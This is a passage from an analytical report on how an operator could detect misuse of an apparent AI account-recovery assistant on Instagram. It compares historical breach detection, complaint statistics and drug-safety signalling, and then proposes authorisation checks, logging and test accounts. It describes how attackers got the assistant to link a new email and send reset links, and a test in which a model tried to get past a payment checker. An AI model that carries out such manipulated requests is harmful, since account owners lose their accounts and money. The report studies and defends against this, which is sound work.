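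The 13% doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targeted civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues have better evidence on one group of hackers, APT28, which US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns and 36% in another. If a report covered ten of the group's targets chosen at random, it would have a 91% chance of including at least one from civil society at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher. But only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 (26%) mentioned civil society. Some reports cover a single attack or piece of software, which would lower the share expected to mention civil society, though probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

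In another case, a commercial report listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews" among the technical traces of an attack. It described the hackers as interested in government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries, but didn't discuss the address as evidence that Tibetans were also targets.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to marketing. Firms publish free reports to attract customers, and activists can rarely afford their services. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't establish this motive. The independent centres also have their own bias towards civil society. The security executive Lenny Zeltser gave a more charitable explanation, telling Cybersecurity Dive that firms sometimes concentrate on areas where they have direct expertise and that government could fill the gaps.

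The study also uses "high-profile" unusually, to mean a victim who represents potential revenue. By this definition David Satter, a journalist well known for criticising the Kremlin, is low-profile, but a little-known bank could be high-profile. The findings therefore support a claim about wealth more directly than one about fame.

Reporters and security firms can publish only what somebody has already found. Selective coverage of famous victims therefore affects detection only when the operator learns of the problem from the press, or when a reporter's call prompts staff to investigate.

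### Attackers who want silence or attention

Thieves who resell usernames try to avoid notice because the buyer loses the name if the platform returns it to its owner. In 2020 a seller on a forum for account thieves offered to change the email address on any Twitter account for $250, or to provide direct access for $2,000 to $3,000. The seller promised a refund for failure to deliver but accepted no responsibility if Twitter later reversed the change or suspended the account, according to the terms quoted by Krebs on Security (2020).

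Attacks on famous victims may be noticed because the attackers who choose those victims want the attack to be seen. A propagandist, for example, needs readers, and a famous account already has them. If this is right, an operator could wait a long time for a sign of thieves who only want short usernames.

The line between attackers who want attention and those who avoid it is blurry. The Telegram account that publicised the pro-Iranian images in 2026 also boasted about valuable usernames, and sellers need some publicity to find buyers. Some attackers with famous targets want to stay hidden. A spy or a tabloid journalist, for example, may want famous people's secrets and hope their victims never find out.

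### Twitter, July 2020

The Twitter takeovers of 2020 are a useful test because the same attack hit both celebrities' accounts and accounts with usernames that people trade. On 14 July hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department and directed them to a fake login page. According to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, which summarises an investigation by New York's financial regulator, some employees reported the calls to the company's fraud monitoring team, but at least one believed the callers. By the next day the hackers had access to the tools support staff used to change an account's email address.

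Just before 2 p.m. on 15 July, the attackers took over several short Twitter usernames and posted screenshots of an internal tool. One of the names, @6, belonged to a security researcher known as Lucky225, who received a password-reset code at about that time. Lucky225 told Krebs on Security that Twitter's tools could change a user's email address without notifying them. At around 3 p.m. the account of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, began promoting a bitcoin scam. Similar posts soon appeared on the accounts of Joe Biden, Elon Musk and other celebrities.

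The owners of the traded usernames were harmed first, as the hypothesis requires, but only by about an hour. The $250 offers had appeared in the days before, which could mean that thefts began earlier, but the hackers gained the necessary access only on 15 July, according to the regulator's timeline. A second Krebs on Security (2020) article also places the haggling over usernames just before the celebrity posts. The attack lasted about 24 hours from the first phone calls, so no victim went unnoticed for months.

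In *An update on our security incident* (2020), Twitter says it became aware of the attack that Wednesday but doesn't say how. Although the bitcoin posts are the obvious explanation, the fraud team had heard about the suspicious calls a day earlier, and the hackers had already posted their screenshots, which Twitter removed at some point. The celebrity victims probably made the attack impossible to ignore, but they may not have provided the first warning.

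The harm that outsiders couldn't see is clearer evidence for the first mechanism, visibility. The hackers targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45, so the other 85 showed no public message from an intruder. They also read the private inboxes of up to 36 accounts and downloaded the stored data of seven or eight. Twitter initially counted eight, none of which had the verification badge it then gave to notable people. Reading the inboxes and downloading the data was probably the most intrusive part of the attack, and no follower could have noticed it. Twitter learned the extent of it by investigating an incident that had become visible for other reasons.

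### Voicemail hacking in Britain

In the 2000s the News of the World, a British tabloid, got stories by having people listen to others' voicemail. The hackers wanted secrecy, and voicemail has no public page to deface. The hacking came to light because the paper printed what the hackers had learned.

In November 2005 the *News of the World* published a story about Prince William's knee injury. The following month, according to *Phone Hacking*, a chapter in the report of the Leveson public inquiry into the press, the Royal Household told the police that someone might be intercepting the voicemail of two aides to Princes William and Harry. A column by the paper's royal editor, Clive Goodman, had contained information that seemed to come from the aides' messages.

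The aides' complaint about voicemail received attention that few others would have, because the aides had unusually good access to people who could investigate. The police unit that protects the royal family took the complaint to the head of the anti-terrorism branch, who opened a secret investigation.

Even so, they took a long time to notice. Phone records from 26 January 2005 to 24 April 2006 show 145 calls from Goodman's home telephone to one aide's voicemail access number and 107 to the other's. The calls in those records therefore began about ten months before the complaint.

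Attribution was hard for everyone. The phone companies said they hadn't realised a stranger could listen to someone's messages in this way, and a detective had to work out how it was done with engineers from Vodafone. To catch the hackers in the act, the police asked the aides to check their voicemail only at two set times a day. If an aide found a message marked as old that they had never heard, someone else had probably played it. Most people who found such a message would have assumed they had pressed the wrong button.

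Another phone company, O2, found that a man posing as one of its employees had twice persuaded customer services to reset an aide's voicemail PIN to the default. This weakness in customer support was much like the one in Meta's system. The case is the best evidence that access matters, because the aide's complaint, made through the right channel, led investigators to a flaw that the companies had missed.

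But many of the victims who hadn't noticed were famous too. In May 2006 a prosecutor wrote that someone had accessed a vast number of voicemail boxes belonging to politicians and celebrities. By July the police had learned that these included the voicemail of Tessa Jowell, then a cabinet minister. Someone accessed the phone of Chris Bryant, a member of parliament, in 2003, and he found out only when he rang Orange, the phone company, seven years later. This suggests that the aides' complaint owed more to the printed stories and their link to the police than to fame.

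Most victims were then not told, for a different reason. By the end of May 2006 the police knew the hacking went far beyond the palace, but they decided not to widen the investigation. They were already handling a record number of terrorism cases, and feared that telling victims would alert the suspects. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Unauthorised tapping into or hacking of mobile communications* (2011) describes how a plan for the police and phone companies to share the job of notifying victims broke down. Only one of the three companies that gave evidence, O2, told its affected customers at the time.

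By July 2011 a new police team had contacted 170 people, out of as many as 12,800 whose details appeared in a private investigator's papers. The larger figure combines names and phone numbers, so it counts some people more than once, and many of them may never have had their voicemail intercepted. Full Fact's *Leveson Report* gives a police estimate of 829 likely victims. In the hypothesis's terms, the police had detected the wider misuse in 2006, and the years of silence that followed were largely due to their failure to investigate further and tell people.

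The greatest outrage came in July 2011, when the press reported that the paper's investigator might have hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a 13-year-old girl murdered in 2002. According to the inquiry's report, public revulsion at this allegation was the ultimate reason for the inquiry. Her murder had made her name widely known, but she was not a celebrity and had none of the money or contacts that usually come with fame.

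### A surge instead of a celebrity

The strongest rival explanation for the Instagram case is that the method became public. When instructions spread, more people try them. They take over both famous and ordinary accounts, and the operator notices the sudden increase in resets and complaints. Famous victims would then appear at about the time of detection without having caused it.

Most of the famous victims could lose their accounts near the end of the attack even if attackers chose their victims at random. Suppose that one in 2,000 victims is famous and that, as in the earlier example, 90% of the 20,225 takeovers happened in the last three days. The first 41 days would produce about 2,000 victims, one of them famous, and the last three would produce about 18,200, nine of them famous. A journalist looking back would find that celebrities lost their accounts just before Meta acted, and might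 reasonably but wrongly conclude that their complaints prompted it to act.

Publicity may also change who the attackers are. A few thieves who want usernames might keep a method to themselves for weeks, until it reaches people who want to embarrass the US government. The number of famous victims would then rise faster than the total number of victims. The known dates fit this account well, since the instructions spread more widely on Telegram the same weekend as the defacements. The research on secret software flaws found that attacks can multiply enormously after disclosure.

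The published instructions could have alerted Meta directly. If a security researcher saw the video and sent it to somebody at the company, Meta could have discovered the misuse without a famous victim or a rise in takeovers. The spread of the method would then have led separately to the famous victims, the surge in takeovers and the discovery.

A surge in volume is a weaker general explanation. Twitter's hackers targeted only 130 accounts, too few to stand out in the platform's ordinary traffic. The royal aides complained about what they read in a newspaper, and there is no sign that a rise in voicemail calls alerted anyone. In both cases, a visible result is more likely to have prompted discovery than the number of victims. But both cases are well known partly because of the people involved, so they are likely to favour an explanation based on fame.

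### Records that would separate the explanations

Meta could probably settle the question for Instagram with a daily count of takeovers and the first internal message in which staff treated them as a problem, because these records would differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Record | If a famous victim alerted Meta | If the volume alerted Meta | If the published method alerted Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
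| Daily takeovers | Any pattern, even a flat one | A sharp rise before the first alert | Any pattern |
| First internal alert | A message about one well-known account | An automatic alarm, or a note about many complaints | A link to a video or a post |
| Timing of the alert | After that account fell | After the rise, perhaps before any famous account fell | After the instructions appeared |
| First search by staff | The history of one account | All recent resets | Requests that match the instructions |

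A flat daily count would nearly rule out volume as the trigger. A sharp rise would leave all three explanations open, because the famous accounts were compromised the same weekend the method spread. To distinguish between them, Meta would need hourly counts, and the first alert would be more useful than the totals.

Even an alert that named the White House account wouldn't show how much fame had sped up detection, because an alarm based on the volume of resets might have gone off soon afterwards. Meta could estimate this by finding the hour when resets first rose above the level that would normally make staff investigate. If the famous victim's case reached staff at 10 a.m. and resets passed that level at 4 p.m., fame brought detection forward by six hours. At about 6,000 takeovers a day, as in the surge example, that would have spared roughly 1,500 accounts. If takeovers had instead continued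 at a steady 460 a day and resets had never passed that level, the famous victim's case might have prevented weeks of further thefts.

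## Could the complaints of ordinary victims have revealed the problem sooner?

As many as 20,225 people lost Instagram accounts before Meta switched off its recovery tool, and few of them could expect a journalist to take an interest. Many complaints together can reveal a problem that no single complaint would, but only if enough victims complain and somebody can tell which complaints are about the same problem.

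### How few victims complain

Fewer than half of fraud victims complain to anyone beyond their family and friends. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that about 45% of victims overall did so in each of three surveys that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017.

| Whom victims complained to | Share of victims |
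|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment service | About 12% |
| A Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints | Just over 2% |
| Local police or a local consumer agency | 1.5% |
| A state attorney general, another state authority or a federal agency | Under 1% |

The complaint rate varied with the type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought fraudulent credit card insurance or computer repairs. One likely reason is that buyers of worthless insurance may not realise it is worthless. Someone locked out of Instagram knows at once that something is wrong, so they should be more likely to complain. But most of the victims Anderson studied could contact a seller, while many Instagram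 users could not get through to anyone.

Because so few victims go to the authorities, a few official complaints can represent many people. NAAG's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), the letter from 41 attorneys general that quoted the Instagram business owner, includes figures from New York. The state's attorney general received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, 783 in 2023 and 128 in January 2024 alone. If fewer than 1% of victims complained to a state or federal authority, the 783 complaints would represent more than 78,000 victims. This estimate is rough because Anderson studied people who had bought something rather than victims of account takeovers.

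The attorneys general sent their letter to Meta's chief legal officer, which got ordinary victims' complaints past the support queue in a way that no victim could alone. But they could tell Meta only that account takeovers seemed to be rising. They noted that the increase came at about the time Meta announced some 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, but said they weren't certain of a connection and asked Meta what it thought the causes were.

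Even the rise in takeovers is hard to measure from complaints. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count depends on how many people are exposed to a harm, how often it happens to them and how willing they are to report it. Grosz and Raval (2024) found that complaints to the FTC rose by 28% when the agency made its online form easier to complete. An easier form could hardly explain New York's tenfold rise, but the letter's other figures are less informative. For example, it reports a 740% increase in Vermont without giving the number of complaints, which in a small state could mean a rise from 5 to 42.

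State complaint offices would have been little help in 2026. Maine and Nebraska each had about 2 victims per 100,000 people. At that rate New York, with about 20 million people, would have had 400 victims, of whom perhaps 4 would have complained to the attorney general. The office would have received about 180 other complaints during the same 44 days if they had arrived at the January 2024 rate.

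### Looking for 23 extra complaints a day

Meta would have received many more complaints than any state did. It hasn't published its support records, but a simple model shows what they might have revealed. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's figures work out at about 460 takeovers a day. The other starting numbers are illustrative:

- 5% of victims complain to Meta.
- Meta normally receives 10,000 complaints a day about hijacked accounts of all kinds.
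- Of these, 20 concern accounts that somebody had just recovered through the AI tool.

The takeovers would then have added 460 × 5%, or 23, complaints a day. Whether anyone could have noticed them depends on how much the daily total normally varies. If complaints arrive independently and average *N* a day, the daily total typically varies by about √*N*, its standard deviation.

If complaints average 10,000 a day, the standard deviation is 100, so a day with 9,900 or 10,100 is normal. An extra 23 complaints is only 0.23 standard deviations, and nobody would notice it. If complaints average 20 a day, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so an extra 23 is about 5 standard deviations. A day with 43 or more complaints would then occur by chance about once in 500 years.

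The pace of the takeovers matters as much as the sorting. In the late surge shown below, only 1% of the takeovers, about 5 a day, happen in the first 41 days.

| Scenario | Extra complaints a day | Standard deviations among 10,000 | Standard deviations among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady takeovers, 5% complain | 23 | 0.23 | 5.1 |
| Steady takeovers, 30% complain | 138 | 1.4 | 31 |
| Late surge, first 41 days, 5% complain | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.06 |
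| Late surge, last 3 days, 5% complain | 334 | 3.3 | 75 |

The 30% in the second row is the share of Anderson's victims who complained to a seller or manufacturer. Even at that rate, the extra complaints would be hard to spot in the total for all hijacked accounts. Waiting longer wouldn't help much, because over the full 44 days the 5% rate would produce about 1,010 extra complaints on top of 440,000, or 1.5 standard deviations. Real complaints also rise and fall with weekends, outages and news stories, so the extra ones would be harder to spot than in the model.

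Sorting the complaints helps much more than persuading more victims to complain. Reducing the background from 10,000 complaints to 20 makes the signal 22 times as strong (√500). To get the same improvement from extra complaints, Meta would have had to raise the share of victims who complain from 5% to 112%, which is impossible.

But sorting doesn't help in the first 41 days of the late surge, when only one extra complaint arrives every four days. That is too few to notice among 20 complaints a day, let alone 10,000. The increase is clear in the last three days, but by then the method has spread and thieves are taking famous accounts too. Complaints could therefore have brought detection forward by a day or two at most. Even that would have mattered a lot, because thieves in this scenario take about 6,700 accounts a day.

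In a middle case, where 10% of the takeovers happened in the first 41 days, as in the earlier surge example, victims would have sent about 2.5 extra complaints a day. No single day would have looked odd, even after sorting. But the cumulative excess would have reached 3 standard deviations after about 30 days, around mid-May and two weeks before Meta's discovery. So ordinary victims' complaints might have revealed the misuse almost at once, after a month or not until the end, depending on daily counts that only Meta has.

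### Why victims can't sort their own complaints

Victims seldom know how a thief got in. One person quoted by NAAG reported that somebody had changed the email address on a Facebook account and removed the phone number. Such changes happen in many takeovers, whatever the method.

Complaints can also be filed under the wrong category. Another victim in the letter reported a stolen account to Facebook "in every way possible", and many of the victim's friends reported it as a fake account. Facebook replied that the account didn't violate its community standards. If Facebook filed the friends' reports under impersonation, they would not be included in any count of stolen accounts.

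The operator therefore has to sort the complaints. For each one, Meta could look up the account, find the last password reset before the owner lost access and record which tool carried it out. It could then count the complaint under the right tool, even if the victim wrote only "I've been hacked".

Meta's tool was also new. The normal rate in the model is 20 complaints a day, but in April 2026 Meta may have had only a few weeks of data to estimate that rate. If the company had doubled the number of people using the tool, normal complaints might have risen from 20 to 40 a day without any misuse. That rise is 4.5 standard deviations, almost as large as the jump from the takeovers.

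### Twelve cards at a supermarket

Banks have a similar problem with stolen card numbers. A cardholder who finds a strange charge doesn't know which shop leaked the number, perhaps months earlier. Investigators therefore look across many misused cards for a shop where all the owners had used them, called the common point of purchase.

In March 2013, card companies told Schnucks, an American supermarket chain, that banks had found fraud on 12 cards used at its shops, according to Help Net Security's *2.4M cards compromised in US supermarket chain breach*. Intruders turned out to have had access to about 2.4 million cards, so the banks had found fraud on about one in every 200,000 exposed cards.

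As far as anyone knows, the 12 cardholders were ordinary victims, so the case counts against the idea that misuse comes to light mainly through famous ones. It does fit the claim that ordinary victims wait for months, since the intruders entered the system in December 2012, 10 to 15 weeks before the first warning. The case is weaker evidence about complaints, because the banks' own software may have detected some of the fraud before the cardholders noticed.

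Schnucks also couldn't tell from the warning where to look. Computerworld's *Schnucks supermarket chain struggled to find breach that exposed 2.4M cards* dates the first alert to 14 March. The company soon ruled out dishonest employees and its payment terminals, and hired Mandiant on 19 March, but couldn't stop the breach until 28 March.

A larger breach at the retailer Home Depot took longer to notice, at least four months. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that banks traced a pattern of card fraud to the company after criminals put batches of stolen cards up for sale on a website. Home Depot confirmed the breach on 8 September 2014, nearly a week after Krebs on Security first reported signs of it, and dated it to April. Thieves may hold stolen numbers for some time before they sell or use them, and until then there is no fraud to trace.

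### How a program finds the shop

*BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for finding the shop where card numbers were stolen. It deals with the problems of two simpler methods. Picking the shop with the most defrauded cards doesn't work, because a large supermarket serves many cardholders whose numbers were stolen elsewhere. The shop with the highest share of defrauded cards may also be the wrong one, since a kiosk with six customers may have three defrauded ones by chance.

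The program starts by assigning one unit of blame for each defrauded card, which it divides equally among the places where the owner used it. Then it estimates the probability that each place was the source of a theft:

probability = (blame + 0.2) / (number of cards used there + 15.2)

The added numbers work as if every place had already served 0.2 defrauded cards and 15 sound ones, so a place needs a fair amount of evidence before it looks suspicious. Next, the program divides the blame for each card again, in proportion to the new probabilities, and repeats these steps until the results settle. The blame for each card always totals one unit, so a supermarket's share falls once another place looks more suspicious.

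Suppose a shop gets all the blame for 200 defrauded cards out of 600, and a kiosk for 3 out of 6. The kiosk has the higher share, at 50% against 33%, but the formula gives the shop a probability of 33% and the kiosk only 15%. In practice, Araujo and colleagues left out places with fewer than five defrauded cards.

The researchers tested the program by adding invented breaches to real transaction records. When 10% of the cards used at a breached place had been defrauded, the program found over 90% of those places, and over 90% of the places it flagged had been breached. When the researchers doubled the number of defrauded cards by adding random ones with no common source, the program could find about 75% of the breached places, but half of its alarms were false.

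In the real records, the program also identified some breaches more than six months before the first news report. A bank might have known about them privately in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that the program would have been first. Four of the five authors worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

The method fails when nearly everyone shops at the same place. Krebs on Security (2015) explains that card networks often send banks a list of compromised card numbers without naming the shop, and that a bank can identify the shop only if most of its customers don't go there anyway. For stolen Instagram accounts, the ordinary login page would present the same problem, since nearly everyone uses it. A recovery tool open to a small percentage of users would be much easier to identify, because most hijacked accounts would have no connection with it.

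### Comparing shares instead of counts

Drug regulators rely on reports, mostly from doctors, patients and drug companies, that somebody fell ill after taking a medicine, and they usually can't search the patient's history for the cause. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared official reports with a more thorough search for side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

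Regulators can still learn something from the few reports they get, by comparing shares. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, took the share of a drug's reports that concern one side effect and divided it by the same share for all drugs in the database. A common version leaves the drug itself out of the comparison group, as in this invented example:

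| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 10% (20/200) of the reports on the new drug and 1% (1,000/100,000) of those on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 10. Evans and colleagues treated a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there were at least three cases and chi-squared, a standard statistical test, gave a value of at least 4. In this example, the chi-squared value is about 160.

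Even heavy under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all reports equally. If doctors reported only 6% of every kind of reaction, the true numbers would be about 17 times larger in every cell of the table, and the ratio would still be 10. The ratio becomes misleading when reporting is uneven. For example, after a newspaper article linking one drug to liver failure, doctors might report that reaction more often for that drug than for others.

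A high ratio is a reason to investigate but isn't proof on its own. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs in Britain and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was meant to treat. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes a test of whether such ratios reveal harm sooner, using 405 important side effects that companies had added to the official information on their drugs. The ratios would have flagged 54% of these side effects earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. They would have flagged another 20% later and missed 27% during the study. But staff would have had to assess about seven signals for each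 one that came early.

This is good evidence that incomplete reports about ordinary people can reveal a problem before anything else. It is less encouraging about speed, because regulators measure the gain in years and an account thief needs only a few minutes. Reports about medicines also tend to be better than complaints about stolen accounts, because Instagram's victims have nobody like the clinicians who report drug reactions. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a review of reporting by physicians, nurses and pharmacists, notes that many signals begin when a clinician decides that an event might be worth reporting.

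However, the ratio of hijacking complaints to all complaints would help with a new tool, because the operator doesn't need to know how many people use it. Suppose that Meta normally received 200 complaints a day about the recovery tool, 20 of them about hijacked accounts, and that hijacking also made up 10% of complaints about other ways to recover an account. If use of the tool doubled, there might be 40 hijacking complaints out of 400, still 10%. If use stayed the same and the takeovers added 23 complaints, there would be 43 out of 223, or 19%.

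That is a ratio of 1.9, just below the threshold that Evans and colleagues chose. But it would pass the test in the European study, which required at least three reports and 95% confidence that the ratio was above 1. These numbers are again illustrative. One extra complaint every four days would barely change the ratio.

### What an agent operator has and lacks

Both methods need a way to link each complaint to a possible cause. Banks can use the card number to list the shops where the card was used, and regulators have standard names for drugs and reactions. An agent's operator has something at least as good if it keeps its logs, because it should be able to look up a stolen account by name and find the tool that changed the account and the address that received the link.

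Somebody also needs a reason to look. Banks have one because they often lose money when thieves use stolen cards. Krebs on Security's *In Home Depot Breach, Investigation Focuses on Self-Checkout Lanes* reports that many banks braced for much bigger losses than from an earlier breach at Target, although Visa and MasterCard were by then reporting far fewer compromised cards than expected. Patients suffer the harm from medicines, but European law sets deadlines for companies to report it. When an agent gives away an Instagram account, the owner bears most of the loss, and Meta is affected only indirectly unless the law makes it pay.

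Card networks can also start an investigation from a pattern of fraud. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) lists fraud losses tied to a common point of purchase among the reasons Visa may require a forensic investigation. The company under suspicion then has five business days to hire an approved investigator. Unlike Maine's breach form, Visa's form for fraud cases includes questions about how the company identified the event and who identified it.

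Finally, someone has to collect the complaints in one place. The European Medicines Agency's drug safety database holds 31.2 million reports, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). In 2025 the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, and about 85% of them drew partly on the database.

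| | Payment cards | Medicines | Meta and Instagram | A small shop with a rented agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from complaint to cause | Card number and list of purchases | Standard names for drugs and reactions | Account name and reset records | Order number and agent logs, if the shop can see them |
| Reason to look | Banks lose money | Legal duty to report | Weak, since the owner bears most of the loss | Stronger if the shop refunds its customers |
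| Central pool | Card networks | Regulators' databases | Meta's own support system | None |

Meta was better placed than most operators because it had all the complaints about Instagram and all the records of password resets, and could have combined them without another company's help. It may have lacked a reason to combine them, or staff whose job was to do so.

A small shop may get too few complaints to notice a pattern. Suppose 100 shops rent the same support agent, and a flaw in it causes one strange complaint a month at each of them. Customers complain to the shop rather than to the company that rents out the agent, so each owner sees one complaint a month and nobody sees all 100. Unless the shops pass their complaints on, the agent could keep making the same mistake at all of them.

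Even a large operator that sorts its complaints well has to wait for victims to notice their loss and report it. But the records it uses to sort a complaint exist before anyone complains. If Meta could respond to a complaint by looking up which address received the reset link, it could have, on the day it sent the link, compared that address with the one on file.

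## What would an operator need in order to catch misuse itself?

Meta could have written a check in a few lines of code to compare the address a thief typed with the one on file. Other kinds of misuse leave no such mismatch, and even a simple check can contain a bug, so an operator needs more than one defence. The six defences below are listed from most to least reliable. Meta has published too little to show exactly how each would have performed, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is given.

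### A fixed rule outside the model

An authorisation check is a fixed rule that an action must satisfy before the software carries it out. The model can request any action, but ordinary code decides whether it happens. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted source of code and validating its output before anything runs. For password resets, the rule could be:

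> Send a reset link only to an address that the owner had verified before this conversation began. Otherwise refuse, and record the refusal.

Here is the rule applied to an invented log of six requests. The software sees everything except the last column.

| Account | Addresses verified beforehand | Address requested | Decision | Who was asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | ann | ann | Send | Owner |
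| Café | joe, till | till | Send | Owner |
| Florist | rosa | zx81 | Refuse | Thief |
| Florist | rosa | zx81, which the agent added a minute ago | Refuse | Thief |
| Tailor | tom-old | tom-new | Refuse | Owner who lost the old address |
| Bookshop | mia | mia | Send | Thief who has broken into Mia's mailbox |

The rule stops the florist's thief on the first attempt, even if that is the only theft in a billion requests, because it checks each request separately. On Instagram it would have blocked the first recorded takeover on 17 April, and the repair Meta promised is essentially the same comparison. The refusals also help with detection, since a sudden rise in them suggests that somebody is trying a new method.

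The florist's second row shows why the rule has to use addresses verified before the conversation. In the takeover TechCrunch described, the attacker began by asking the assistant to add a new address. If the software had added it and then checked the updated file, the new address would have passed. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues more generally that the data a rule relies on must never come from the model's output and must stay fixed for the whole conversation.

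Many operators may lack such a check without realising it. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for connecting models to tools (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a programmer choose which tools an agent may use. But unless the programmer adds one, none of them applies a fixed rule to the values the model fills in, such as the account that will receive a payment.

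In a demonstration using a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a request to redirect a shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default software carried it out. A checking program called ScopeGate refused the same request because the account wasn't on the shop's approved list. ScopeGate also refused all 48 hostile requests in a prepared set, and all 29 unauthorised requests that a model produced over 40 rounds of trying to get past it.

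ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate requests, but that is too few to show that it rarely refuses honest users. If it refused a quarter of all legitimate requests, it would still have about a 6% chance of accepting ten in a row. The tests also exposed a bug in an earlier version, which had let through a malformed payment amount. Meta also blames a bug in its case, in a check that was supposed to exist.

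*Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets out properties that would limit the harm from such failures. It describes the check as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, P is a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the set of rules. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, so no model takes part. The tool can't run unless the decision is "allow". If the rules are unavailable or the agent's record is invalid, the decision is "deny". Meta's software did the opposite and sent the link even when the comparison didn't happen.

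### Owners who have lost their old address

The rule would harm people like the tailor. Suppose 10,000 locked-out owners use the tool each day and 5% of them no longer control any address on file. The rule would turn away 500 genuine owners a day to stop 460 thefts. Helping those owners may have been one of the tool's purposes. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), lists relinking a lost email address among the jobs Meta gave the assistant.

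In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account: a recovery code the owner had saved, a code sent to an address the owner had verified, a code sent to a trusted friend or relative, and a repeat of the identity check the owner passed when opening the account. The guidelines cover people who log in to government systems, so they don't bind Meta, but Meta faces the same problem.

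An owner who never passed an identity check can't repeat one, so NIST requires one of the other three methods for such accounts. Under that rule, somebody who opened an Instagram account with only an email address, and never saved a recovery code or named a friend to help with recovery, might lose the account for good. A human agent could make exceptions, but thieves could request them too.

Registering a second address in advance reduces the number of people in this position, and NIST requires services that send recovery codes to let each user register at least two. If owners lose each address 5% of the time and the losses are independent, 0.25% lose both, so the 500 owners a day would fall to 25. In practice people often lose two addresses together, for example when they leave a job, so the improvement would be smaller.

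### Logs that connect a request to its result

A log can catch what a faulty check lets through, provided it records enough to repeat the comparison. Of the 17 elements that Pustozerova and colleagues propose for incident reports, six matter most for a password reset:

| Element | What it would contain for a stolen Instagram account |
|---|---|
| Message history | The request to link a new address |
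| Tools actually used | The reset tool, the account name, the address and the reply "link sent" |
| Data read and written | Any address that the agent looked up or added |
| Agent identity | The identity under which the agent called the tool |
| Delegation chain | An unidentified person in a chat, then the agent, then the email system |
| Authentication tokens | The credentials that the agent used |

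This list could still omit the most important fact, the address on file. The agent would have recorded that address only if it had looked it up, and in Meta's system separate code handled that lookup. An operator therefore also needs to record the addresses on file when the conversation began and what happened to the account afterwards, such as a new password, a login or a changed username.

With those fields, a program could search every night for links sent to an unverified address. Even one result would prove that the authorisation check had failed, whether the person who asked for the link was a thief or an honest owner like the tailor. On Instagram, the search would have found the bug on the first night. If the thefts came at a steady pace, about 460 people would have lost their accounts by then, instead of as many as 20,225. If most of the thefts came in a late surge, about 5 people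 would have.

The search has to run separately from the check, because if they share faulty code, they will make the same mistake. An intruder may also alter the log, so Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to store an agent's full context in a form that nobody can change unnoticed.

Storage needn't cost much if the operator records selectively. If each session produces one entry with a dozen short fields, taking up a kilobyte, a million sessions a day produce a gigabyte. Recording everything the model read and wrote might take a hundred times as much. Pustozerova and colleagues favour extensive records so that investigators can trace what happened and who or what caused it, but they acknowledge that nobody has studied in depth how to balance this against cost and privacy.

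Combining the records may be harder than storing them. In their NIST review, Rao and colleagues identified fragmented logs as one obstacle. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 experts from universities and industry and staff from more than ten federal agencies. At a large company, the chat, the reset tool and the login system may keep separate records. Unless all three use the same session number, nobody can easily follow one request from beginning to end.

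### Test accounts and decoys

An operator can also test its live assistant by trying to steal an account from it. A program opens a chat, names a test account that the company owns, and asks the assistant to send a reset link to an address that isn't on file. If the link arrives, the program alerts the security team. An hourly test could have revealed Instagram's bug within an hour of its appearance, perhaps before any thief found it.

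Staff would still have to search the logs for earlier victims. The test also has to run on an account that has the faulty feature, and parable thought Meta was trying the tool on only a percentage of accounts. If the percentage was 10%, a single test account would probably have missed the feature, but 50 randomly chosen accounts would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of including at least one that had it.

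Agents are harder to test this way because, as Rao and colleagues note, the same instruction can produce different results each time. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one of 20 attempts, a daily test would take 20 days on average to find it, while an hourly test would have a 71% chance of finding it on the first day. A bug in ordinary code, like Meta's, should show up much more consistently.

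An operator can detect thieves directly by creating decoy accounts that nobody uses. Since these accounts have no real owner, any successful recovery is misuse or a staff mistake, and false alarms are very rare.

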